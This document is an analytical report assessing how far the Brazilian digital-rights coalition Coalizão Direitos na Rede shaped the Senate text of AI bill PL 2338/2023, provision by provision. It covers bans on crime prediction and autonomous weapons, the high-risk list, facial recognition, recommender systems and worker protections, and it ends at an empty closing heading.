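# How far Coalizão Direitos na Rede shaped Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

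## The bill, the coalition and how to judge influence

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, the "Rights on the Net" coalition) is a network of more than 50 Brazilian civil-society and academic organisations that work on digital rights. It has taken part in the debate on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020. Its main concern since 2023 has been PL 2338/2023, a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would give Brazil a general AI law. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has yet to vote on it. The Senate text contains much that CDR wanted and some things it opposed. Many other groups wanted or opposed the same things, so the text alone is a poor guide to CDR's influence.

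### The coalition and its methods

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) listed 51 members when it wrote to the Senate on 30 June 2022. They included consumer associations (Idec, PROTESTE), research centres (InternetLab, Data Privacy Brasil), university laboratories, a community radio association, hacker clubs and Instituto Alana. According to the coalition, its members had already helped to shape the Marco Civil da Internet, which sets out rights and duties online, and the general data protection law (LGPD).

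A CDR working group handles AI. In 2022 its coordinators, or "focal points", were Cynthia Picolo of LAPIN, an internet policy laboratory, and André Fernandes of IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife. A few specialised members seem to do the drafting. Three people from LAPIN wrote CDR's August 2023 technical note on PL 2338 (Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira, 2023), and another coalition member, Me Representa, reviewed it.

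Written proposals are the coalition's best-documented tool. The 2022 submission runs to 23 pages before the list of members and covers definitions, competition, copyright, banned uses, transparency, liability, impact assessments and oversight. In the 2023 note, CDR edits the bill's text, with an article's original wording in one column and suggested wording in the other, which a legislator's adviser could copy straight into an amendment. CDR had already published a letter of support for PL 2338 in June 2023, so it was asking for changes to a bill it publicly backed.

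Members also speak at hearings, though often in their own organisation's name. In September 2024 Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio, which is on the 2022 member list, appeared at a Senate hearing on self-regulation. The bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), identifies him only as a director of ITS Rio. Members often publish open letters in their own name too. Transparência Brasil, also on the 2022 list, used its *Open letter* to call for more transparency and civil-society participation in the debate on the bill. Campaigns supply evidence as well as pressure. Azevedo and colleagues cite Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights"), a campaign against facial recognition, for wrongful arrests after errors by the technology. Meetings with legislators and their staff are the hardest of these methods to assess, because they leave few written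 records.

### The sequence of texts

The baseline is PL 21/2020, which Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced in February 2020. The Chamber passed it under an urgent procedure on 29 September 2021, in a version by its rapporteur, Luísa Canziani. A rapporteur is the legislator who drafts the text on which a committee or chamber votes. The bill was mostly a list of principles. Azevedo and colleagues objected that it required no impact assessment, did nothing to eliminate the most dangerous uses and made injured people prove that a developer or operator was at fault.

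The Senate took a different approach. In February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists with 18 legal experts. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. After public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists, the commission published a full replacement draft on 6 December 2022, based on risk management and enforceable rights. Pacheco introduced that draft as PL 2338 in May 2023, so the two texts are nearly the same for the purpose of tracing influence.

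A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, then rewrote the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes circulated a first version in April 2024. A formal report was on the committee's agenda for 18 June (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2024), and Gomes read out a revised report on 4 July. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), a system built on existing sector regulators replaced the plan for one central authority during this period. The committee put off its July vote, and the next version, dated 28 November, had lighter duties for high-risk systems.

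Senators filed 47 amendments on 2 December alone, and Gomes revised the text on 3 December and again on 5 December, the day the CTIA approved it. According to the Senado Federal's record, the committee accepted 27 amendments in full and more than 50 in part. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December, with four senators recorded against. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) attributed the committee's approval to an agreement between party groups. Brasil de Fato had also reported that the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the earlier vote, five months before the approval.

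The official record lists every amendment under a senator's name, but not the association, ministry or campaign group that may have supplied the wording.

### What the Senate text contains

The bill sorts AI systems by risk. It bans uses that pose excessive risk, including autonomous weapons, social scoring by public authorities and crime prediction based on a person's traits or past behaviour. It also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as facial recognition in a street, with exceptions for criminal investigations, missing persons, arrests and other cases. High-risk uses, such as recruitment, student selection, welfare eligibility and some medical diagnosis, are allowed but carry extra duties. The main duty is an algorithmic impact assessment, which analyses a system's effects on fundamental rights and includes measures to reduce harm. Everyone affected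 by an AI system has rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination. If the system is high-risk, Zanatta and Rielli explain, people can also demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and request human review, within limits that protect trade secrets and allow for the state of the technology. Oversight falls to the SIA, a national governance system in which the data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate sector regulators such as the Central Bank and the health agency Anvisa.

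### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and the Chamber created a special committee in April. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence* notes that Canziani, formerly rapporteur of PL 21/2020, chairs the committee and that Aguinaldo Ribeiro is its rapporteur. In December 2025 the government added a companion bill to create the SIA. *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, explains that only the executive may propose such administrative structures.

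On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, and Motta made progress conditional on talks with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) also reported that condition. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) appeared.

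The elections have passed with no visible progress on the bill. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still placed it in the Chamber on 5 November, and news coverage up to early December shows neither a report from Ribeiro nor a vote. The Chamber has meanwhile passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets, which Motta welcomed on 3 December (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). If deputies make significant changes to PL 2338, it must go back to the Senate. Any verdict on CDR's influence therefore applies to the Senate text of December 2024, and a later version could reverse some of the coalition's gains or losses.

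### The other actors

Technology and industry associations, including the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), pressed for lighter obligations. Ministries and federal agencies also had stakes in the bill. The ANPD, for example, lobbied for the oversight role, according to Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). Police and security interests had reason to care about the rules on facial recognition and crime prediction. Artists' groups, with the singer Marisa Monte as an early advocate, wanted credit and payment for creative work that developers use to train AI. The Commission of Jurists wrote the first version of the bill, so its members may be the source of anything it already contained in December 2022.

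CDR and these actors sometimes overlapped. Bruno Bioni, co-director of Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' draft, and his organisation belonged to the coalition. Zanatta and Rielli wrote their analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, so they are well informed but have an interest in the outcome.

### Four questions for each provision

Public documents cannot show everything that moved a rapporteur. They do allow the same four questions about each provision:

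1. Did CDR ask for it before it appeared in a draft?
2. Does the wording match CDR's proposal?
3. Who else asked for it, or had already written it?
4. Do the drafters credit CDR?

Timing is the easiest to check. CDR's 2022 submission came five months before the jurists' draft, and its 2023 note came eight months before the first CTIA version. But an earlier date only counts if CDR made a definite request. On oversight, CDR questioned in 2022 whether Brazil should keep creating new authorities, then asked whether a law without an independent regulator would exist only on paper, so that passage cannot count as a demand for the SIA. An earlier date also doesn't establish who influenced whom. The jurists had been at work for more than four months when the submission arrived, and Bioni was involved in both circles, so some ideas may have passed from the commission to the coalition.

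Shared wording is stronger evidence, provided it is distinctive. The 2023 note proposed extending the principle of auditability to a system's whole life cycle, and the December 2024 text has auditability "throughout the AI system's lifecycle". But the original bill already used the life-cycle phrase a few lines further down, in a principle on tracing decisions, so a drafter could have carried it across without reading CDR's note. An unusual definition or exception would be stronger evidence than a stock phrase of AI policy.

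Looking for other sources of a provision takes the most work and often does the most to weaken a claim of influence. When Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) asked for bans on manipulative systems and social scoring, it footnoted the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law. The jurists could have drawn on that proposal directly. Where several groups made the same demand, CDR may still have mattered by adding weight or supplying usable text, but its share of the influence is smaller and harder to establish.

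Credit from the drafters would be the most direct evidence of influence, though politicians thank people for many reasons. The most useful credit would tie a named group to a particular change. Zanatta and Rielli report that when Gomes presented the final report to the CTIA on 5 December 2024, he stressed the support of CDR, the banking federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP. A rapporteur who wants votes has reason to advertise backing from both sides, and supporting a finished text doesn't show that a group wrote any clause in it. At the same meeting, the committee's chair congratulated Pacheco on a personal effort to find consensus, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

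If CDR asked for a provision before it appeared in the bill and the wording matches, the coalition is a possible source. It becomes a probable source if no other source fits as well, or if someone who drafted the text confirms it. Work that a member did in its own name, such as Bioni's for the jurists, shows the influence of people around CDR but is weaker evidence that the coalition itself had influence.

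One common error in judging this sort of campaign is to credit a coalition just because a bill satisfies some of its demands. CDR's list of demands was so broad that some matches were likely whatever the coalition did, since the jurists drew on the same international debate.

The opposite error is to overlook influence that only prevented a worse text, because a clause that never passed leaves no trace in the final bill. To credit CDR with prevention, we need evidence that someone proposed the worse text and that CDR opposed it before it failed, along with some sign that the opposition mattered. In the last week of the committee stage, for example, Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting the copyright and worker-protection provisions, and Gomes refused. Artists and unions had also mobilised over the bill, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of CDR's influence.

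PL 21/2020 is the most significant bill that CDR may have helped block. The Chamber had already passed it, and if the Senate had approved the same text, Brazil could have ended up with an AI law made up mainly of principles. The Senate archived PL 21 on the day it passed PL 2338. Azevedo and colleagues attribute the creation of the Commission of Jurists to the reaction of "various sectors" and civil society against PL 21. Even this account, which is the coalition's own, does not single out CDR.

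## Provisions that match the coalition's demands

Four of ten specific demands that CDR made between June 2022 and May 2024 match the Senate text at least in part. The Senate banned crime prediction and autonomous weapons, named high-risk uses in the bill itself and gave the data protection authority a coordinating role. CDR's influence is most likely in the ban on autonomous weapons. It is possible in the ban on crime prediction and the high-risk list, but other sources could explain those provisions about as well. The case that CDR influenced the choice of regulator is weak.

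The table uses the earlier standard for calling a source "possible" or "probable". "No verdict" means a match with the December 2024 text is unconfirmed, so the demand doesn't count as evidence for or against CDR's influence.

| Demand | CDR first asked | First draft containing it | Senate text | Other possible sources | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on crime prediction | June 2022 | April 2024 | Ban on predictions from traits or past behaviour | European Parliament vote, May 2023 | Possible |
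| Ban on autonomous weapons | June 2022 | April 2024, with conditions | Ban | International campaigners; defence and diplomatic interests | Probable, for removing the conditions |
| Fixed list of high-risk uses | May 2024, after its removal | Jurists' draft, December 2022 | List restored, with a condition on health | Jurists' draft; EU law | Possible, as a defensive gain |
| Bans that also cover development and distribution | May 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None identified | No verdict |
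| Separate definitions of developer, supplier and deployer | August 2023 | Unconfirmed | Accounts conflict | None identified | No verdict |
| Protection of vulnerable groups as a founding principle | August 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Constitution; laws on children, older people and disability | No verdict |
| Independent regulator | August 2023 | Jurists' draft, without guaranteed autonomy | ANPD coordinates sector regulators | Jurists; the ANPD itself | Weak |
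| Audits open to accredited researchers | August 2023 | Unconfirmed | Auditability is a principle; researchers' access unconfirmed | EU Digital Services Act | No verdict |
| Public-sector transparency | August 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Access to Information Law | No verdict |
| Environmental disclosure | August 2023 | Unconfirmed | Environmental protection is a founding value; disclosure unconfirmed | European Parliament amendments | No verdict |

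### Crime prediction

Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Commission of Jurists to ban predictive policing in June 2022. It argued that the software relied on opaque, racist and inconsistent data and had no proven benefit for public safety. The jurists did not agree to a ban. Article 17 of the May 2023 bill classified individual assessments of the risk of offending or reoffending as a high-risk use (item XI), so police could still carry them out. It also classified software that searches large datasets for hidden patterns in crime as high-risk (item XII).

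Azevedo and colleagues renewed the demand in August 2023. They argued that listing these systems as high risk amounted to approving them. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found bias against Black people in COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. They also argued on constitutional grounds that the state may punish people for what they do, but not for who they are. Their proposed text moved both items into the article on banned uses.

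Article 13, item V of Gomes's April 2024 draft banned systems that assess people's personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour, "criminal or not", to estimate the risk that they will commit an offence or reoffend. This was a clear change from the May 2023 bill, in the direction CDR had requested.

The wording that reappeared in 2024 does not show that Gomes worked from CDR's note, because both CDR and Gomes reused language from item XI. That language includes *pessoas singulares*, the European Portuguese legal term for individuals. Brazilian law normally uses *pessoas naturais*, as the bill does elsewhere, so the jurists probably took *pessoas singulares* from the Portuguese version of the European Commission's 2021 proposal.

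The new ban was also narrower than CDR's request. It left out the proposed ban on searching crime data for patterns, and it doesn't clearly cover software that forecasts where crimes will happen. Brasil de Fato reports that the approved bill lists investigation and security services as high-risk, so some police analytics probably remain legal. CDR seems to have accepted the compromise, since it left item V unchanged when it sent Gomes line-by-line changes in May 2024.

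Gomes could have taken the idea from Europe. On 11 May 2023, a few days after Pacheco introduced the bill, a vote in the European Parliament backed a ban on predictive policing. Azevedo and colleagues cited the vote in support of their proposal. It came too late to affect the jurists, but Gomes had eleven months to learn of it before publishing the April draft. By then the EU had also agreed on its AI law, which included a narrower ban.

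Some evidence suggests that the provision originated in Brazil rather than Europe. CDR made the request in June 2022, almost a year before the European vote, in a submission addressed to Gomes by name, as well as to Pacheco and the jurists' chair. In its 2023 note, it then gave senators a clause they could use. But Gomes did not follow CDR on facial recognition, its other main demand on policing, so he did not accept its advice on the subject as a rule.

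Both explanations could be true. CDR may have persuaded Gomes partly by pointing to the European vote. If so, it contributed by bringing a foreign precedent into the Brazilian debate. But Gomes's advisers may equally have known of the vote already. Based on the documents alone, CDR and the European Parliament are both possible sources of the ban, though testimony from one of the advisers could settle the matter.

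### Autonomous weapons

The case that CDR influenced the bill is stronger for autonomous weapons, because the drafters had no obvious foreign law to copy. The coalition asked for a ban in 2022 and again in 2023. The May 2023 bill did not include one.

The April 2024 draft introduced a partial ban on autonomous weapons, covering only those that did not allow meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or involved violations of international humanitarian law. Operators of other autonomous weapons would have to limit where and when a weapon could act, approve decisions about its operational context and be able to stop it. The draft also required a technical and legal review before development, purchase or use.

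On 9 May, fifteen days after the draft became public, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five allied groups objected to its provisions on autonomous weapons in a letter to Gomes. They called the provisions "surprisingly permissive" and asked for an unconditional ban, arguing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. They feared that the draft would open the way to autonomous weapons in domestic policing, and they cited the Constitution's commitment to the peaceful settlement of conflicts. They said any detailed rules on such weapons should go in a separate law, after a fuller debate. According to the letter, no national AI law contained rules of this kind.

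The final text moved towards that position. Brasil de Fato lists autonomous weapons among the banned systems and mentions no conditions. Vilela writes in the newspaper BSB Capital that the ban covers systems that "select and attack targets without human intervention".

Other people may have wanted the same change. CDR's letter drew on material from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign. Diplomats or the armed forces may also have disliked seeing rules for weapons in a general AI bill. As CDR pointed out, the April draft excluded national defence from the law's scope yet regulated weapons. But CDR asked for a specific change soon after the draft appeared, and the Senate text is close to what it wanted. No other possible source has a comparable documented request. CDR is therefore a probable source of the change, though the evidence is circumstantial.

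The practical value of this gain is less certain. If the Senate text still excluded national defence, the ban would not apply to the military and would mostly restrain police forces and private users.

### The high-risk list

CDR defended the jurists' list of fourteen high-risk uses, which was already in Article 17 of the May 2023 bill. A list gives people affected by those uses some certainty, because the extra duties do not depend on a regulator later deciding that a system is dangerous.

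Gomes's April 2024 draft replaced the list with thirteen criteria, such as the number of people affected, the potential for discrimination and the difficulty of reversing any harm. After a public consultation, the SIA, the proposed network of regulators, would use these criteria to decide which systems were high risk.

CDR and its allies objected that the change suspended duties that companies considered burdensome and gave Brazilians weaker guarantees than Europeans. Health was their main example. The April draft suggested that regulators consider health applications when there was a risk to people's physical integrity, a condition absent from the May 2023 bill. The groups replied that nobody can cleanly separate managing health services from caring for patients. They cited an automated calculation of kidney function that treated Black patients differently and left them at the bottom of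 transplant lists for years.

They proposed keeping the criteria and restoring ten of the fourteen uses. Most of the uses they left out concerned biometric identification and police work, which they wanted the Senate to ban instead. Idec (2024), a consumer institute and CDR member, had sent the committee its own comments on the draft the day before, noting some relevant advances but also a series of problems. Its submission therefore adds detail to CDR's campaign but is not an independent source of pressure.

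The list returned. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes's latest draft in late 2024 listed both excessive-risk and high-risk systems. Lobbying by technology companies and the CNI had by then already helped to stop one attempt at a committee vote. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide for companies from the Minas Gerais industry federation, places the list in article 14 of the approved text. Its examples correspond to at least seven of the ten uses on CDR's list:

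- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity
- student selection and assessment
- recruitment, promotion and dismissal
- eligibility for public services
- the classification of emergency calls
- autonomous vehicles
- health applications

CDR didn't get everything it wanted in these provisions. According to FIEMG, health applications count as high risk only when they could create significant physical or mental risks. A condition of the kind CDR opposed therefore survived, though it now includes mental harm. The organisations that develop, distribute or deploy a system are also the first to classify it, in a documented preliminary assessment.

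CDR opposed the worse April draft before it failed, but the evidence doesn't show that this opposition made a difference. Senators who disliked the draft could have gone back to the list of uses in the jurists' version or drawn on the one in the EU's law. Combining general criteria with named uses was also an obvious compromise between the two Brazilian drafts, so the similarity to CDR's proposal is only modest evidence of its influence.

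### The regulator

CDR first took a definite position on oversight in August 2023. The May 2023 bill left the executive to designate a "competent authority". Azevedo and colleagues wanted the law to guarantee this authority functional, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy. They argued that it needed protection from political as well as commercial pressure because it would have to supervise other parts of the state. They also asked for secure terms for its directors and a rule that no executive body outside the authority could overturn its decisions on appeal.

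They did not insist on a new agency. They wrote that expanding the ANPD's remit would be acceptable if it received wider powers, more money and enough expert staff, but they did not propose the ANPD themselves.

The Senate text makes the ANPD coordinator of the SIA. This is compatible with CDR's position, but CDR's influence is a poor explanation for it, because the jurists had already provided for an authority and the ANPD itself lobbied for the role. CDR had also welcomed a central body that would interpret the law for everyone, whereas the Senate divided the work between the ANPD and sector regulators. By May 2024 the coalition was adapting to that arrangement, and its proposed wording allowed sector regulators to set exceptions to the list of high-risk uses.

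The Senate could not have met the whole demand, because the administrative structures had to come from the government's companion bill. That bill and later budgets will determine whether the ANPD gets the staff and money that CDR made a condition of its support.

### Six demands without a confirmed match

In May 2024, CDR and its allies asked for the bans to cover development and distribution as well as use. They argued that a ban is pointless if a company may still build a dangerous system in Brazil and pass it on to others. News reports that the bill "bans" a technology don't specify which of these activities it prohibits.

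CDR's request for new definitions would affect who carries which duties. The May 2023 bill distinguished between suppliers, who develop systems, and operators, who use them. CDR proposed three roles: developers, who build and train a system; suppliers, who make it available to others; and deployers, who put it to use. One organisation could have several roles. For instance, a city health department that built its own system to process data on dengue patients would be both developer and deployer. FIEMG's guide to the Senate text is inconsistent. One chapter describes the original two roles, while another refers to those who develop, deploy or distribute a system, which would be close to CDR's proposal.

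CDR wanted the bill's founding principles to include the protection of vulnerable groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. The May 2023 bill already banned systems that exploit these groups' vulnerabilities and required systems aimed at them to be understandable to them. A reference to vulnerable people in a later draft would therefore be weak evidence of CDR's influence unless the draft listed their protection among the founding principles.

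The audit proposal was more distinctive. CDR wanted to let the regulator inspect systems despite trade secrecy, order external audits and accredit research institutions to see audit data. To protect companies, the proposal let auditors demand confidential information only when it was strictly necessary and they had a well-founded suspicion of a breach. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledged the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent for giving outside researchers access. The Senate text includes auditability as a principle, but this does not by itself give universities any right of access.

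CDR drafted a new article for public bodies. It would require any agency that develops or uses AI to publish the system's supplier, price, risks and energy use, along with ways to contest its decisions, without waiting for a request. High-risk systems would also need a published impact assessment. CDR based the article on Brazil's access-to-information law. Because the list is specific, a close match in the Senate text would be good evidence of influence.

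CDR also wanted every AI company to document and disclose its systems' environmental effects, including energy and water use. The FIEMG guide lists environmental protection among the bill's founding values, but that value was already in the May 2023 text, before CDR made its request. This general commitment does not require companies to publish any figures. CDR pointed to European Parliament amendments in asking for the disclosure duty, so if the bill included one, Europe would again be another possible source.

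### Copyright and the artists' campaign

The copyright provisions that survived Marcos Rogério's attempt to delete them mainly benefit artists and other rights-holders. CDR started from nearly the opposite position in 2022, when it asked the jurists to keep and extend an exception that let developers train AI on protected works without permission, at least for research, development and innovation. It wanted the exception to cover images and other works as well as text.

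The coalition argued that text and data mining extracts information from a work without competing with it. It gave the example of an immunologist who used photographs of a parasite to train software that could recognise the parasite through an ordinary microscope. The coalition said that having to find and pay every photographer could have made the project impossible.

By August 2023, Azevedo and colleagues were asking for regulators and research centres to have access to the training data of generative AI, partly to find out who was profiting from protected works. They now requested an exemption from payment only for non-profit research. They also proposed a principle protecting Brazil's cultural diversity, but their stated concern was the erasure of traditional knowledge.

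Artists and rights-holders made the case for payment for training data. In April 2024 a group of organisations sent senators a letter, published by the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil (2024), asking them to include proposals on AI and human creation in PL 2338. The proposals included strict liability for AI developers, meaning liability without proof of fault, and a rule that developers should always bear the burden of proof. CDR also criticised fault-based liability, but the two campaigns did not overlap on payment for training data. CDR therefore deserves little credit for what artists won, or for any gain for journalists and news publishers, who had a similar interest in payment.

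### The jurists' draft and the question of credit

The strongest alternative explanation for much of what CDR welcomed in the bill is that it came from the Commission of Jurists. The commission's draft already contained rights to an explanation and to contest decisions, a role for humans in automated decisions, and bans on manipulative systems and social scoring by public authorities. CDR had asked for all of these in June 2022. It had also asked for bans on predictive policing and autonomous weapons, which the jurists did not include. The jurists mostly accepted requests that also appeared in European and other international texts, which suggests that they and CDR drew on common sources more than that CDR influenced them directly.

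The bans on crime prediction and autonomous weapons first appeared in Gomes's April 2024 draft, so the jurists cannot be their source. CDR's best claims to influence therefore concern the second stage of drafting, in the Senate committee.

Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reports that senators approved the bill by a symbolic vote, without recording individual ballots. Voting records therefore cannot help show which provisions the coalition influenced. In June 2024, Gomes traced the committee's mandate to the jurists' final report. No jurist is known to have credited CDR's 2022 submission, and when Gomes publicly mentioned the coalition's support in December 2024, he did not link it to any clause.

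## What the coalition lost, and to whom

CDR lost most clearly on facial recognition, recommender systems and worker protections. Senators took recommender systems off the high-risk list in a deal between the government and the opposition, after lobbying by technology companies. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) pressed for weaker worker protections and largely got them. It is less clear who wanted the police to have more freedom to use facial recognition. Industry also lost on some issues, most notably copyright.

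Paula Guedes of CDR's AI working group set out the coalition's priorities at a Senate hearing on 2 July 2024. According to the Senate transcript, she supported the draft that Gomes had published on 18 June but named two urgent problems. The draft let police use live facial recognition in some cases, and it left credit scoring off the high-risk list. She argued that people need credit to exercise many other rights and that automated scoring can discriminate.

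CDR seems to have lost on both facial recognition and credit scoring. The facial-recognition exceptions stayed, and FIEMG's examples from the approved high-risk list do not include credit scoring. The banking federation Febraban supported the final text, but this doesn't show that banks asked for credit scoring to be left out.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems select and rank the content that a platform shows each user. Article 14 of the June 2024 draft classed them as high-risk when platforms used them on a large scale to maximise people's time and engagement. The April draft had no list of high-risk uses, so the clause entered the bill when Gomes restored the list. It is unclear who proposed the clause, but CDR is unlikely to have done so, because the lists it proposed in August 2023 and May 2024 did not include recommender systems.

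At the July hearing, the clause's main advocate was Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation. He said search engines and social networks supplied about two-thirds of the traffic to news sites, and that their recommender systems often put advertising revenue and engagement ahead of quality. Guedes welcomed the return of the high-risk list but did not mention this item.

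The coalition or its members had taken up the demand by early December at the latest. CDR published a warning about setbacks and threats in the bill on 29 November. Four days later, Data Privacy Brasil, a CDR member, objected to the attempt to delete the clause. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) argued that recommender systems designed to hold people's attention can harm them.

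Gomes removed the clause on 5 December. The Senado Federal transcript of that day's committee meeting shows that he accepted, in whole or in part, amendments from Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas. He rejected two amendments that would have kept or reworded the clause, and another that would have covered large-scale content distribution on services open to minors. He argued that the clause was too generic and could harm freedom of expression.

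Gomes cut two provisions on "information integrity", the bill's term for access to reliable, diverse and accurate information. One was a criterion that let regulators add high-risk uses based on threats to information integrity, the democratic process or political pluralism. The other was an article that required developers to assess such risks before selling a system. The bill kept information integrity only as a founding principle.

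CDR's André Fernandes told Agência Brasil (in a report republished by Brasil de Fato) that the cuts weakened the text but might have little effect because the principle remained. That seems too optimistic about recommender systems, because high-risk status would have obliged platforms to assess their algorithms and a general principle does not.

Fernandes attributed the cuts to pressure from Gomes's own political base, which supported former president Jair Bolsonaro. RSF blamed technology companies as well as far-right parties. In Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), Senate sources told the news outlet Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. The Senate refused to release its visitor lists for 3 to 5 December, citing the data protection law. The evidence makes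 corporate influence likely but doesn't show who wrote these particular amendments.

Marcos Rogério argued that rules for platforms belonged in separate laws. Under his amendment 157 (Rogério, 2024, *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*), which Gomes also accepted, only specific legislation could regulate online content in ways that might affect free expression. This included rules on AI for moderating and recommending content. The amendment relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which any restriction on expression must be set out in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Rogério wanted to stop regulators from restricting speech through rules that Congress had not approved.

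This argument has some force against giving regulators broad powers over information integrity. Even Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who favoured the bill, told Núcleo that specialists had no common understanding of the concept. The argument is weaker against the recommender clause, because Congress would have written that clause into law itself. High-risk status would also have required assessments and safeguards without ordering platforms to remove any post. RSF's Bia Barbosa similarly said that information integrity concerned the reliability of systems and should not force platforms to moderate individual posts.

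The separate bill on digital markets does not fill the gap. It would create a unit in the competition authority, Cade, to oversee competition in digital markets, according to Imirante's *Câmara dos Deputados adia votação do projeto de regulamentação das big techs* (2026). The Chamber postponed the vote on 17 November, and Altoé's *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026) reported a second postponement a week later. Deputies had passed the bill by 3 December, when Câmara dos Deputados reported that Motta welcomed the approval.

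### Facial recognition

The May 2023 bill allowed live facial recognition in public spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a court authorised it. Gomes's April 2024 draft dropped the requirement for a federal law and allowed the technology in four situations:

- criminal investigations and trials, with a judge's prior approval, if there was reasonable evidence against a suspect, no other way to obtain the proof, and the offence was not a minor one
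- searches for crime victims and missing people, or serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety
- crimes in progress that carried a maximum prison sentence of more than two years
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions

Only the first of the four exceptions explicitly required a judge to approve use of the technology in advance. In their letter of 9 May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies proposed deleting all four. They argued that none of them would stop cameras from scanning everyone who passed, including people in no police database. They added that the exception for crimes in progress could greatly increase the number of Brazilians whose biometric data the police held.

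The public-security case for the exceptions is that cameras can check far more faces than officers can, which matters when police may have little time to find a kidnapped child or a dangerous fugitive. The April draft also limited police to using the technology when it was proportionate and strictly necessary, and required a public official to review each algorithmic match.

CDR replied with cases in which facial recognition had failed. Police in Bahia violently stopped a mother and son after a false match, and officers in Sergipe escorted an innocent football fan through a packed stadium. Sergipe then discontinued its system. The coalition also cited studies showing that the technology makes more errors with Black people, especially Black women. It cited research by the monitoring project Panóptico, which found that Bahia could have bought 1,500 ambulances with the money it spent on facial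 recognition.

These cases show that wrongful stops happen and can be serious, but not how often they happen or how many missing people and fugitives the police find with the same systems. Human review might prevent some wrongful arrests, but it would not address CDR's objection to scanning everyone in a public place.

CDR did not get its ban, because the Senate kept exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people and arrests. The coalition's public position may have softened too. Shortly before the committee vote, Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that police should use facial recognition only in cases with a legal basis and court authorisation. That is closer to the May 2023 bill than to the ban Guedes had requested in July. It could have been a fallback position or Fernandes's own view.

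No known document shows which police body, ministry or senator asked Gomes to widen the exceptions. The police would gain the most from the wider exceptions, but that alone does not prove they lobbied for them.

Emotion recognition received less attention. In its May 2024 letter, CDR cited a news report about schools in Paraná that used facial recognition to monitor pupils' emotions, and proposed extending the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities to cover systems that restrict children's development or harm their mental health. Brasil de Fato's examples of systems banned by the Senate text did not include emotion recognition, so it probably remains legal in at least some settings.

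### Worker protections and liability

Article 58 contained the protections for workers. In late November 2024, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers who belong to the communication-rights group Diracom, wrote in Brasil de Fato that the new draft had removed most of these protections. The deleted rules included measures to reduce the risk of mass layoffs and a guarantee that a person would review automated decisions affecting workers. They said the CNI had pressed to remove worker protections.

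The remaining provisions were mostly guidance for public policy, including support for training programmes. On 5 December Gomes rejected three further amendments to this part of the bill, arguing that it contained only minimum guarantees and left the details to the executive. Industry therefore failed to get the worker provisions deleted, but it had already won most of the substantive changes it wanted.

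Senator Humberto Costa told the committee that app workers were already losing access to their platforms without knowing why, and asked for human review of such decisions. Some workers would still have a right to human review under the bill's general rules, because recruitment, promotion and dismissal are on the high-risk list. The loss matters most for workers managed by systems not classified as high-risk. Data Privacy Brasil also regretted the change, citing the Constitution's provision on protecting workers from automation, but still supported the November draft as a whole.

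CDR and artists' groups opposed making victims prove fault in civil liability cases. Technology associations objected that the bill's liability and penalty rules would be among the strictest in the world and would drive away research. In late November the draft still had rules on liability for harm, according to Valente and Martins. News accounts of the Senate vote don't cover what victims would have to prove, so it is unclear which side did better.

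### What industry won and lost

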